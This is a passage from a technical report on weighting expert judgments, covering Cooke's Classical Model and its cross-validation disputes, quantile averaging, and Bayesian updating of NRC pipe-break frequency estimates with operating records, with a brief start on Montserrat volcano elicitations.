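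Most panels still include one or two experts who do well, but they are hard to find without a test. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and peer opinion rarely identify the best performers. A team that picks its AI risk panel by reputation will therefore probably get poor ranges from most of its members.

Some of the low scores may result from the choice of questions. The chi-square calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same kind of quantity in several places or years. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 calibration questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A worldwide surge in attacks would push many of the answers above the experts' medians at once, and the calculation would count that surge several times.

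Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates how much dependence between questions affects calibration scores. In a simulation with 50 strongly related questions, 57% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. For three real studies with 18 to 21 questions each, Calleo's main estimate is that each set of questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figure depends on how one models the relationships between questions.

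The simplest correction divides the chi-square figure by the ratio of actual to effective questions. If ten questions counted as only five effective ones, expert B's 15.0 would become 7.5, and the score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06. Calleo applied this correction to 453 experts in 45 published studies. The share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75% to 61% with a ratio of 1.5, and to about 53% with a ratio of 2, so even a large correction left about half of them failing. In the political violence study, all 15 experts Calleo scored were below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came near 0.05 after it.

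In his 2016 supplement, Cooke argues that clients should want the independence requirement because an expert who needs to see a few answers before widening a range is less useful than one who doesn't. This is a reasonable argument about experts who learn during the test, but it does not address surprises that affect several answers at once. An expert can have the right range for every region and still miss several answers because of one global event.

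### Do calibration weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the calibration-weighted and equal-weight pools in the 33 studies by their combined score, which is statistical accuracy times information. The calibration-weighted pool scored higher in all but one study, and its score was typically more than three times as high. Hemming and colleagues include the 45 older studies and count 76 of 78 in which calibration weights did better.

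These results are in-sample, meaning that the studies used the same questions to set the weights and to score the pool. Dong and colleagues add that the combined score is also the formula that sets the weights, which may favor the method. Without the optimized cutoff, equal weights had better statistical accuracy in 30% of the 33 studies, so the method's wins were not automatic. But the usual procedure picks the cutoff that gives the pool its best score on the same questions, so a good score is weak evidence that the pool will do well on others.

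In an early critique, *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Duke University decision analyst Robert Clemen asked how the model performs on questions that did not set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question. He removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and used the new pool to predict the missing answer. Calibration weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, calibration weights would win at least that often about 21% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant.

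Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers, confirmed them, and replied with a different test on 13 studies that each had at least 16 calibration questions. Cooke split each study's questions in half, set the weights on one half, graded both pools on the other, and then swapped the halves. Calibration weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still low. The 26 comparisons are not independent, though, because the two halves of a study share the same experts. Some of the wins also mean little. In a study of soil, both pools had a statistical accuracy of 0.001 or less on both halves, and calibration weights won only because their ranges were slightly narrower.

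Cooke also argued that Clemen's test is biased against calibration weights. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, so the new pool leans toward them when it has to predict that answer. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted all ten tosses, they get equal weight, and the pool gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32.

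The example is less decisive than it looks because it assumes an even split of heads and tails, which is when removing one toss does the most harm. If the coin is fair, weights learned from nine tosses predict the next toss worse than equal weights do, because they follow chance differences between the experts. Some of what Cooke calls bias is therefore a genuine loss of accuracy from learning weights from few questions. A better objection to Clemen's test is that removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, so the test combines predictions from about ten different pools, none of which is the one the client would use.

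Other researchers then got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng ran tests like Clemen's and found a significant advantage for calibration weights across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's values differ widely from the published ones. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and calibration weights performed better in 45 of the studies.

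Colson and Cooke used a corrected version of Eggstaff's program on the 33 newer studies. They set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the combined judgments on the other 20%, averaging over every way of choosing the 80%. Calibration weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and calibration weights did better in 42. Calleo's remaining objection is that random splits put related questions in both the set used for weighting and the set used for testing. An expert who happened to be right about a global surge in violence gets credit for it both when the weights are set and when they are tested. Keeping related questions together would be fairer, but none of these studies did so.

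Clemen's question about honesty got a less satisfying answer. The model rewards honesty in the long run, but not on each question. In a ten-question test, an expert who knew nothing could give eight enormous ranges and two absurd ones, one far too high and one far too low. If the true values for the other eight questions happened to split evenly around the expert's medians, the expert would score 0.83. The information score makes this trick less effective but doesn't eliminate it.

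Cooke replied that scoring each question separately has worse faults, and gave an example with two weather forecasters. When the first gives a 15% chance of rain, it rains on 15% of those days, and the first's other forecasts are just as accurate. When the second gives any figure below 50%, it never rains, and above 50% it always does. The quadratic score, a standard question-by-question score, rates the second forecaster higher, by 0.835 to 0.665, though that forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But the second forecaster's figures correctly separate wet days from dry ones, so a user who noticed the pattern could forecast perfectly. The Classical Model would give this forecaster almost no weight, which is sensible if the client will use the stated probabilities as they are, as most clients do.

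### Narrower ranges at some cost in accuracy

Calibration weights score higher than equal weights in these tests because they produce narrower ranges, even though those ranges are less well calibrated. In the 33 studies, the calibration-weighted pool had about twice the information of the equal-weight pool on new questions, so its ranges were roughly half as wide. Its statistical accuracy was about three quarters of the equal-weight value when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights. In the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for calibration weights and 0.54 for equal weights.

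Cooke and colleagues consider this loss modest, because a perfectly calibrated expert's score would average 0.5. That benchmark is slightly too low for such short tests. A study with ten calibration questions, the most common number, leaves only two for grading, and on tests of two or three questions a perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.55. A moderately overconfident pool, whose 90% ranges contained only three quarters of the answers, with misses split evenly between high and low, would average 0.41 to 0.44. The equal-weight pools therefore scored about as well as a perfectly calibrated pool would, and the calibration-weighted pools scored about as well as the moderately overconfident one.

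Equal weighting also offsets much of the error from poorly calibrated experts. Although most experts in the 33 studies failed the 0.05 test, the equal-weight pool failed it in only one study. When experts are wrong in different directions, their pooled range is wide and usually contains the true value. But if the pooled range for each of ten AI failure modes covers three orders of magnitude, the ranges will all overlap and the ranking will be of little use. Calibration weights can narrow the ranges, but a team that mainly wants to avoid missing a serious risk may prefer the wider ones.

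The optimized cutoff may do more harm than good. In Calleo's simulations, eight experts answered 20 calibration questions and then 40 new ones, and the results were graded with a standard score for quantile forecasts instead of the model's own formula. Calibration weights did 13% to 19% better than equal weights without the cutoff, but only between 6% better and 1% worse with it. Colson and Cooke found that the cutoff improved the pool considerably, but they measured this on the same questions used to choose the cutoff. Together, these results suggest overfitting, although simulated experts are an imperfect guide to real ones.

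The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. The weights can be set using any 13 of those questions, which gives 560 possible combinations. Eight experts got some weight in at least one combination, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to the entire total, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues say that such tests validate the method and not any particular set of weights, which gives a client who relies on one set reason for concern.

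### Are some experts consistently better?

Calibration weights make sense only if experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each question in a panel and randomly reassigned the experts' ranges to imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times per study. If good scores were just luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones.

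The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of 49 studies and above their 95th percentile in 20. Only two or three studies would be expected to pass the 95th percentile by chance. The authors estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

The result is good evidence that experts differ in skill. It doesn't refute the assumption that equal weights are at least as good, though Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, because ten questions may be too few to show how much better some experts are than others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites this objection from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who point out that the weights are uncertain and that equal weighting avoids the problem. Related questions can also make an expert look consistently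 bad, because one wrong belief about a region will make them miss every question about it.

### Most of the testing comes from the developers

Cooke co-wrote the comparisons covering the 33 and the 49 studies. One of Eggstaff's co-authors, Thomas Mazzuchi, later worked with Cooke on the larger set. Colson and Cooke judge a program's reliability by whether its output exactly matches that of Cooke's own software. The Classical Model's developers have published their data, so anyone can check the results, and Calleo's program reproduced the scores of a separate open-source package. But the developers also chose the measure used for grading, and narrow ranges can make up for lower accuracy on that measure.

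Researchers outside the group have been more cautious. Hemming and colleagues applied the model to 58 experts in eight groups, who had answered 13 questions about the future state of the Great Barrier Reef. They found that calibration weights could improve the groups' judgments, but that there was "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". They think the main benefit is having evidence for the chosen pool, even if that is the equal-weight one.

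*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares the chi-square test with four other measures on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies. The measures behave differently, so choosing the chi-square test adds further uncertainty to the weights.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) is an early application with AI models as the experts. It uses Cooke's weights to combine the answers of several language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, but were not best on every measure. They helped most when some models were unreliable, while majority voting and plain averaging were competitive when all the models were strong. This fits the results from human panels, where calibration weights helped most when the best expert was very good.

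### Why averaging quantiles gives overconfident results

A team without special software might take a shortcut and average the experts' 5% values, medians and 95% values separately. This method, called quantile averaging, differs from the equal-weight pool, which averages the experts' probabilities.

Cooke and colleagues illustrate the problem with quantile averaging using two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and contains no value that either thought likely. The equal-weight pool gives a range from about 0 to about 11. The width of the quantile-averaged range is just the average width of the experts' ranges, so disagreement between the experts adds nothing to the uncertainty.

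Quantile averaging is also a third kind of mean, alongside the arithmetic and geometric ones. If F and G are the experts' cumulative distributions, the averaged quantile at probability r is ½(F⁻¹(r) + G⁻¹(r)). The slope of a quantile function is one divided by the density, so differentiating gives

1/h = ½(1/f + 1/g)

where f and g are the two experts' densities at their own r-th quantiles and h is the density of the result. That makes h the harmonic mean of f and g.

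In the 33 studies, the quantile average scored below 0.05 on statistical accuracy in 18 cases and below 0.001 in nine. Averaging quantiles also makes single best guesses less accurate. In the salmonella study, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both the equal-weight and the calibration-weighted pools were close to the true value of 200. Over 570 questions, the typical error of averaged medians was 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times the error of the calibration-weighted pool's median. Cooke and colleagues describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means the calibration-weighted pool's error is 39% smaller. Most of that reduction comes from pooling whole distributions, since the calibration-weighted pool's error is only about 12% smaller than the equal-weight pool's.

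Some statisticians nevertheless recommend quantile averaging. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if every expert is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities gives a combined distribution that is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that quantile averages are better calibrated in this case, though still somewhat too wide. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites work in which quantile averaging also beat linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

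Which average to use depends on the inputs. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that when the individual ranges are too narrow, the quantile average can be too narrow as well. It suggests choosing between the two averages empirically and also offers a compromise between them. For expert panels, the evidence against quantile averaging is fairly clear, because most experts' ranges fail the test. Quantile averaging is better suited to well-tested forecasting models than to a panel on AI risk.

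### Rare events

Rare failures don't supply calibration questions. An expert can give a 90% range for the yearly rate of a catastrophic breach, but nobody will ever learn the true rate, only whether a breach happened.

Checking small probabilities directly takes far more cases than any panel has. If one expert says that a failure has a 1 in 100 chance per deployment-year and another says 1 in 1,000, it would take about 300 deployment-years without a failure to reject the first expert's figure at the 5% level. Separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 deployment-years. By then the record would be long enough to estimate the rate directly, and the experts' estimates would matter much less.

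Analysts therefore test experts on more common quantities and assume that the skill carries over. For AI, these might be next quarter's counts of reported incidents. An expert who is good at predicting these counts understands reporting habits and recent trends, but may know little about a kind of attack that has never succeeded. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that if experts' scores differ for reasons specific to the calibration questions, cross-validation results might not extend to the questions the study is about. Most panels can't check their real forecasts, but those that follow one system for years, such as the volcano panel on Montserrat, can eventually check some of them.

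Statistical accuracy also doesn't measure how far off an expert's estimate is. If an expert's 95th percentile for the cost of an incident is $1 million, a true cost of $1.1 million and one of $1 billion affect the score equally. For ranking rare and severe risks, the second error is far worse. An expert can be well calibrated on ten ordinary questions and still be unable to estimate how bad the worst 5% of cases could be.

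The assumption that skill carries over is most plausible when the rare event is an extreme case of something common, such as a large data leak with the same causes as small ones. It is least plausible for failures with no smaller version to learn from. For those, a high score is still useful evidence that an expert is honest about uncertainty in general, but it is a poor reason to give that person 99% of the weight.

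## Updating an expert estimate with operating records: pipe breaks in nuclear plants

A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a nuclear reactor loses cooling water faster than its normal pumps can replace it, usually because a pipe has broken. US plants must have emergency cooling that could cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. In the early 2000s the NRC was considering looser requirements for the largest breaks, so it needed to know how often breaks of each size occur. There had been a few small breaks and no medium or large ones, which was too little data to estimate these frequencies, so the NRC asked experts. Analysts revisited the experts' estimates using operating records in 2008 and again in 2025, so the case shows Bayesian updating in practice over two decades.

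### The 2008 expert estimates

The NRC tested its method on its own staff and then recruited 12 experts from reactor makers, utilities, laboratories, consultancies and foreign safety bodies. After some training in giving numerical judgments, several of the experts calculated "base cases", which are break frequencies for a few precisely described pipes. They used operating records for some base cases and computer models of crack growth for others.

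With the base cases, experts did not have to estimate tiny frequencies directly. They could pick a base case and estimate how many times more or less often another pipe would break, giving a middle value and a range with a 5% chance that the true value lay beyond each end. The experts prepared their answers at home, explained them in day-long individual interviews, and could revise them after seeing the group's results. Most started from the operating record and adjusted it for changes such as new kinds of corrosion. Their estimates therefore already reflect the record up to about 2003, so a later update that included those years would count the same data twice.

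The experts largely agreed on the causes of breaks, but their frequency estimates differed widely, especially for larger breaks, because those required more extrapolation. For boiling water reactors, one of the two types in the United States, the group estimate was 650 breaks per million plant-years for openings wider than half an inch and 7.3 per million for openings wider than 7 inches.

### One expert and a 41-fold difference

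The 7.3 is the geometric mean of the answers. Their arithmetic mean is about 260 per million. Without a correction for overconfidence, the arithmetic mean is 41 times the geometric mean.

Nearly all of the gap comes from one expert, identified only as Panelist C. Panelist C was worried about corrosion cracks in the large recirculation pipes of boiling water reactors and expected a failing pipe to go straight to a large break. This expert therefore gave breaks of about 2, 3 and 7 inches roughly the same frequency, while the others thought the larger breaks were much rarer. For breaks over 7 inches, Panelist C's figure was about 100 times higher than the others'.

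Operating experience since then can't settle the disagreement. If Panelist C accounts for most of the arithmetic mean of the eight experts' estimates for boiling water reactors, Panelist C's own estimate was about 2 breaks per 1,000 plant-years. US boiling water reactors ran for about 674 reactor-years between 2005 and mid-2024 without a large break. The chance of that was about 25% at Panelist C's rate and over 99% at the geometric mean, so two decades of operation across the whole US fleet favor the lower estimate by a factor of only four.

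### How the update works

Suppose breaks occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of y breaks in T years then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(y | λ) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^y / y!

The usual prior for such a rate is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/b, and its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two. Factors that don't contain λ drop out when the result is rescaled, which leaves

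λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + y in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is

(a + y) / (b + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of a events in b years. A little algebra turns the posterior mean into a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

(a + y) / (b + T) = [b / (b + T)] × (a / b) + [T / (b + T)] × (y / T)

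The experts' estimate has a weight of b / (b + T), so b is the prior's equivalent exposure, meaning the amount of observed operation that would carry the same weight. In the earlier example of a plant losing grid power, b was 44 years and T was 9.2, so the prior had 83% of the weight. The experts' weight shrinks as exposure grows, unlike in a fixed-weight blend, and the record has more than half the weight once T exceeds b.

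The shape parameter a controls how wide the prior is relative to its mean, and a smaller a gives a wider prior. Since b equals a divided by the mean, an expert's estimate counts as more years of data when its range is narrower or the event is rarer.

Two standard priors have a shape of 1/2. The Jeffreys prior adds half an event and no exposure (a = 1/2, b = 0), and analysts use it when they want the result to depend almost entirely on the record. The constrained noninformative prior keeps the experts' mean and is otherwise as vague as possible. Its equivalent exposure is 1 / (2 × mean).

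### Small breaks in boiling water reactors

*Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) compares the NRC's expert estimates with the operating record from 1988 to 2007. The paper supplies inputs for the risk models that the NRC keeps for each US plant.

Those models define a small break in a boiling water reactor as an opening of half an inch to 1 inch, a range the experts had not been asked about. Eide and colleagues interpolated between the experts' figures for larger and smaller openings and got 2.79 breaks per 10,000 calendar years for openings over 1 inch. Subtracting this from the 6.50 for openings over half an inch leaves 3.71. Reactors run about 90% of the time, so dividing by 0.9 gives 4.12 per 10,000 critical years, meaning years in which the reactor is actually running. (A summary table later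 in the paper has 6.01 for the same quantity. The same method gives that figure if the cutoff is 2 inches, so it is probably left over from an earlier version.)

The record contains no small breaks in 574.5 critical years. With the Jeffreys prior, this gives a rate of 0.5 / 574.5, or 8.70 per 10,000 critical years, about twice the experts' 4.12. Eide and colleagues judged that a rate based on no events might be too high, so they kept the experts' figure.

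They did not update the estimate, but it is easy to illustrate what an update would do. A prior with a shape of 1/2 and the experts' mean has an equivalent exposure of 0.5 / 0.000412, or about 1,214 years. Adding the empty record gives

(0.5 + 0) / (1,214 + 574.5) = 0.00028

or 2.8 per 10,000. The experts have 68% of the weight.

| Estimate | Small breaks per 10,000 critical years |
|---|---|
| Experts | 4.12 |
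| Record alone, with the Jeffreys prior | 8.70 |
| Fixed-weight blend of these two, 75/25 | 5.27 |
| Bayesian update of the experts' estimate (illustration) | 2.80 |

The fixed-weight blend is higher than the experts' estimate. That must be wrong, because 574.5 years without a break should lower the estimated frequency of breaks, or at least not raise it. The error comes from treating 8.70 as an observation. The observed rate is zero, and the 8.70 comes entirely from the half event that the Jeffreys prior adds. A team that blends expert estimates with incident data has to watch for this error whenever a failure mode has no recorded incidents.

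The experts' 68% weight depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Eide and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the experts' range and got a shape of 0.391 and an equivalent exposure of 950 years, which would give an updated estimate of 2.6. If the experts had given a narrower range, with a shape of 2, their equivalent exposure would be 4,854 years and they would get 89% of the weight. Overconfident experts therefore get too much weight, which is a serious problem because many experts fail calibration tests. The NRC tried to limit this problem by widening the narrowest expert ranges.

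The operating record has little effect on estimates for rarer events. The experts estimated 0.148 breaks wider than 5 inches per 10,000 critical years. With a shape parameter of 1/2, that estimate carries as much weight as about 34,000 years of data, so 574.5 years without such a break would lower it by less than 2%.

### What zero events can show

If events occur at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a record with no events gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/T on the rate, but no lower bound. For the 574.5 years without a small break, the upper bound is 52 per 10,000 years, almost 13 times the experts' estimate.

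Any single figure between zero and that bound is a convention. For its 2008 comparison, the NRC used the rate that gives a 50% chance of seeing no breaks in time T, which is about 0.7/T. US boiling water reactors had run for 1,023 reactor-years by the end of 2006 without a break over half an inch, so this method gave 5.5 breaks per 10,000 calendar years, compared with the experts' 6.5. This agreement only weakly supports the experts, because an estimate of 0.65 would have fit the record at least as well.

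Reclassifying a single borderline event can also triple an estimate. In 1991, a leak at the Oconee plant averaged about 80 gallons per minute but briefly reached about 130, above the small-break threshold of 100. The NRC counted it as a small break, while the database that Eide and colleagues used classed it as a very small one. For pressurized water reactors, the other US type, that database lists no small breaks in 1,179 critical years, which gives an estimate of 4.2 per 10,000 critical years with the Jeffreys prior. Counting Oconee would raise the estimate to 12.7.

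### Counting the same years twice

The illustration for boiling water reactors counts the quiet years before 2004 twice, a flaw that would matter in a real analysis. It updates on all 574.5 years of a record that runs from 1988 to 2007, but the experts already knew about most of that record when they gave their estimates in 2003 and early 2004.

Eide and colleagues avoided this mistake for pressurized water reactors. The experts had put small breaks there at 19.6 per 10,000 critical years, well above the historical rate, because they were worried about a newer kind of corrosion cracking. The fitted prior had a shape of 0.382 and an equivalent exposure of 195 years. Eide and colleagues updated it only with data from 2004 to 2007, which contained no small breaks in 252 critical years:

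0.382 / (195 + 252) = 0.00085

That is 8.5 per 10,000. Using the whole record from 1988 would have given 2.8, a third as much. It would also have defeated the purpose of asking the experts, who had raised their estimate because they thought the older years were a poor guide to the future. Eide and colleagues suggest that the experts' original estimate might still be better for plants that were especially prone to the new cracking.

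Boiling water reactors probably added about 120 critical years between 2004 and 2007, if their share of the record was similar. Updating only on those years would lower the experts' 4.12 to about 3.7 rather than 2.8, so most of the drop in the illustration comes from double counting.

### Priors that move too little or too much

A gamma prior can also keep an estimate too low when the data show that the experts were badly wrong. Suppose a hypothetical group of reactors has three small breaks in its first 50 critical years, a rate of 600 per 10,000 critical years. With the prior that Eide and colleagues fitted for boiling water reactors, the updated estimate is only 34 per 10,000. At that rate, the chance of three or more breaks in 50 years would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the updated estimate is hard to reconcile with the data.

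Under the original prior, the probability of three or more breaks was about 3 in 100,000. A record this unlikely under the prior is a clear prior-data conflict. The update handles the conflict badly because a gamma distribution has a light upper tail, meaning that its density falls exponentially at high rates. The prior therefore gives almost no probability to rates near 600, and three events are too few to outweigh it.

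One remedy is a prior with a heavier tail, such as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Another is a mixture, which might put 90% of the weight on the experts' prior and 10% on one with a much higher mean. Bayes' rule updates both parts and shifts weight toward the part under which the record was more probable. The table compares these priors on the actual record and the invented one.

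| Prior | No breaks in 574.5 years | Three breaks in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, as fitted by Eide and colleagues | 2.6 | 34 |
| Lognormal with the same mean and the same ratio of 95th percentile to median | 2.2 | 190 |
| Mixture: 90% the gamma above, 10% a gamma with a mean 100 times higher | 2.7 | 570 |

(Posterior means, per 10,000 critical years.)

All three priors give similar estimates when the record fits the experts' view, but they differ by a factor of up to 17 when it doesn't. Eide and colleagues started with lognormal distributions and replaced them with gamma distributions that had the same mean and the same ratio. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes the estimate much less responsive to surprises.

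Before any data come in, the mixture's mean is about 11 times the experts' estimate, because a 10% chance of a rate 100 times higher accounts for most of the average. The mixture therefore works best when there is at least some exposure to count.

Very wide priors have the opposite problem, in that an empty record lowers them too easily. The four years of data on pressurized water reactors cut the estimate by more than half, from 19.6 to 8.5, even though a true rate of exactly 19.6 would have given a 61% chance of seeing no breaks in those years. The mean of a wide prior depends heavily on a small probability of very high rates, and a few years without a break are enough to rule those out. For a ranking, it is therefore worth also reporting the posterior median, which is less sensitive to the tail.

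### The 2025 re-examination: counting cracks instead of breaks

In 2016, the NRC dropped the idea of looser requirements for the largest breaks. It revived the idea in 2024, partly to allow more highly enriched fuel, and therefore needed to know whether the experts' estimates still held. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) tested the estimates in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, using 20 more years of records on pipes wider than 6 inches.

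There were still no large breaks to count, so Sallaberry and colleagues split the frequency into two factors:

break frequency = precursor rate × probability that a precursor becomes a break

The precursors here are cracked or leaking welds that need repair. An analyst can update the estimate of how often these occur even if a large break has never happened. The same split could work for AI failures that have countable precursors.

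The analysis had four steps:

1. Count the precursors from 1970 to 2004 and from 2005 to mid-2024.
2. Use the earlier period to build a prior for the precursor rate, and update it with the later one.
3. Take the probability that a precursor becomes a break from the experts' answers in the 2008 study.
4. Multiply the two distributions by drawing random values from each.

In the third step, Sallaberry and colleagues calculate the probability that a precursor becomes a break by dividing the experts' break frequency by the precursor rate as it stood in 2004. For the hot leg, the pipe that carries hot water out of a pressurized water reactor, the medians were about 0.12 small breaks and 115 precursors per million years. This implies that about one precursor in 1,000 would become a small break. Sallaberry and colleagues assume that this probability is still valid today.

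So the crack counts update only the estimate of how often cracks occur. The chance that a crack will turn into a break still comes from the experts. If improved welds also lower that chance, the new estimates are too high. If the experts were wrong about it, 20 years of crack counts have not corrected the error. Panelist C's main disagreement with the others was over this chance.

### How much did the estimates fall?

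Sallaberry and colleagues find that pipe breaks wider than about 7 inches are at least ten times less frequent than the 2008 study estimated. They attribute the difference to more resistant materials, changes in water chemistry, treatments that reduce stress in the welds, and more inspections.

The counts for boiling water reactors support this explanation. Precursors in the larger pipes fell from 648 in 965 reactor-years to 28 in 674, a sixteenfold drop in the rate. But the count in the larger pipes of pressurized water reactors rose from two in about 1,281 reactor-years to eight in about 949. That is more than five times the earlier rate, so the lower break frequencies for these reactors can't simply reflect fewer cracks. More frequent inspections may have found cracks that were once missed, or part of the drop in break frequencies may come from the new way of calculating the total. Running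 the new method on the records up to 2004 alone would show how much of that drop comes from the data.

One weld on the hot leg shows how sensitive the numbers are. Its prior rate is 140 per million weld-years, based on one crack through the full thickness of the metal, found at the V.C. Summer plant in 2000, in 7,163 weld-years. The later record has no such cracks in 3,371 weld-years. The report says it uses a constrained noninformative prior, which has a shape of 1/2 and would be worth about 3,580 weld-years here. The updated rate should then be about 72 per million weld-years, but the report gives 12.8.

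This record can't justify anything close to an elevenfold drop, since one crack over both periods combined still gives 95 per million. The published range is also wider than a gamma distribution with a shape of 1/2 allows. The software may have used something like a very wide lognormal prior, which would give about 17 per million with the same prior mean. If it did, the weld shows how a record with no events can lower a wide prior too easily.

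The result also depends on what counts as a precursor. Between 2005 and 2009, inspectors at US plants found six cracks at this kind of weld that went only part of the way through. Sallaberry and colleagues leave them out of the update, which is consistent if the probability of a break also refers only to cracks that go all the way through. Counting the six would raise the updated rate with a shape of 1/2 to about 935 per million, 13 times the rate without them.

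The results for boiling water reactors are also inconsistent. The report lists an average probability of 0.69% that a precursor in a recirculation pipe becomes a small break. But dividing the published break frequencies for two recirculation welds by their precursor rates gives 0.14%, the same as for the hot leg of a pressurized water reactor. With the listed value, small breaks at these welds would be five times as frequent, and breaks over 7 inches about three times as frequent. By a rough sum of the published figures, neither this discrepancy nor the hot-leg one alone would bring the overall drop for breaks over 7 inches below tenfold, but the exact figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

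### The sensitivity studies and the untested factor

Sallaberry and colleagues tested how much their priors matter. For the hot-leg weld, adding a partial crack to the earlier record raised the updated precursor rate by 84%, while pooling the weld with similar ones at the steam generator lowered it by 34%. For a recirculation weld in boiling water reactors, a prior based only on data from before 1989 gave about twice the rate of a prior that also used data up to 2004. They consider these changes small compared with the uncertainty about whether a precursor becomes a break.

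That is true, but it also means the new data don't reduce the largest source of uncertainty. For a break over 7 inches in the hot leg, the listed 90% range for this probability spans a factor of about 1,700.

The only test of this factor was to leave out one of the nine experts whose answers went into it, Bengt Lydell, whose calculations had supplied the 2004 precursor rates and who co-authored the re-examination. According to the report, this changed the averages by 2% to 13%, but the averages printed beside those percentages differ by much more, in one case by a factor of 4.5. The percentages fit the final results better, so the mistake is probably in the printed averages. Either way, leaving out one expert shows little about whether the other eight were right.

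The record could be used to test part of this factor directly. Recirculation pipes in US boiling water reactors had 578 precursors between 1970 and 2024, and none became a break of 100 gallons per minute or more. By the same rule as before, the upper 95% bound on the probability that a precursor becomes such a break is 3/578, or 0.52%. The listed average of 0.69% is slightly higher, which suggests the experts were somewhat too pessimistic about small breaks, provided the two sources define precursors in the same way. For breaks over 7 inches, the listed average is about 1 in 6,000, and casting the same doubt on it would require about 18,000 precursors without a break of that size.

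As a separate check, Sallaberry and colleagues simulated how cracks grow in the hot-leg weld. No simulated crack led to a break, so they again used the 3/n rule, where n is the number of simulated weld histories. They ran the equivalent of about 286,000 histories under one set of assumptions about stress in the weld and about 1.5 million under another, so the second upper bound was five times lower. They describe this second bound, 0.034 small breaks per million years, as equivalent to the estimate of 0.018 from operating records. But the bound falls as more histories are simulated without a break, and three times as many would have put it below 0.018. Its closeness to the estimate therefore depends on how many histories were simulated and doesn't confirm the estimate.

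## Expert panels and eruption records at Montserrat and Campi Flegrei

The nuclear experts estimated the frequency of large pipe breaks that nobody has ever seen, so two decades of records could test their figures only indirectly. Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat could check many of their forecasts, because they gave probabilities for explosions, collapses and new lava while the volcano was producing all three. Campi Flegrei, a volcanic crater many kilometers wide on the edge of Naples, last erupted in 1538, so volcanologists had to build a forecasting system without instrument records of any eruption there.

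### How the Montserrat scientists were scored

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 after several centuries of dormancy. Thick lava piled up into a dome over the vent, and parts of the dome repeatedly collapsed into pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, report that one of these flows killed 19 people in June 1997, and that the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000.

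Formal elicitation began on Montserrat within weeks of the first explosions. In 1976, the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe had kept people evacuated for months because of an eruption that never developed, while scientists quarreled in public. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, explains that this experience led him and a colleague to propose using the Classical Model in volcanic crises. The Montserrat eruption was the first where anyone tried it.

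The team wrote only a few calibration questions, in a hurry. One asked what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide were due to pyroclastic flows, and another the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Over the next decade, more than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory, and nearly all of them took part in elicitations. Their scores varied so much that the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest.

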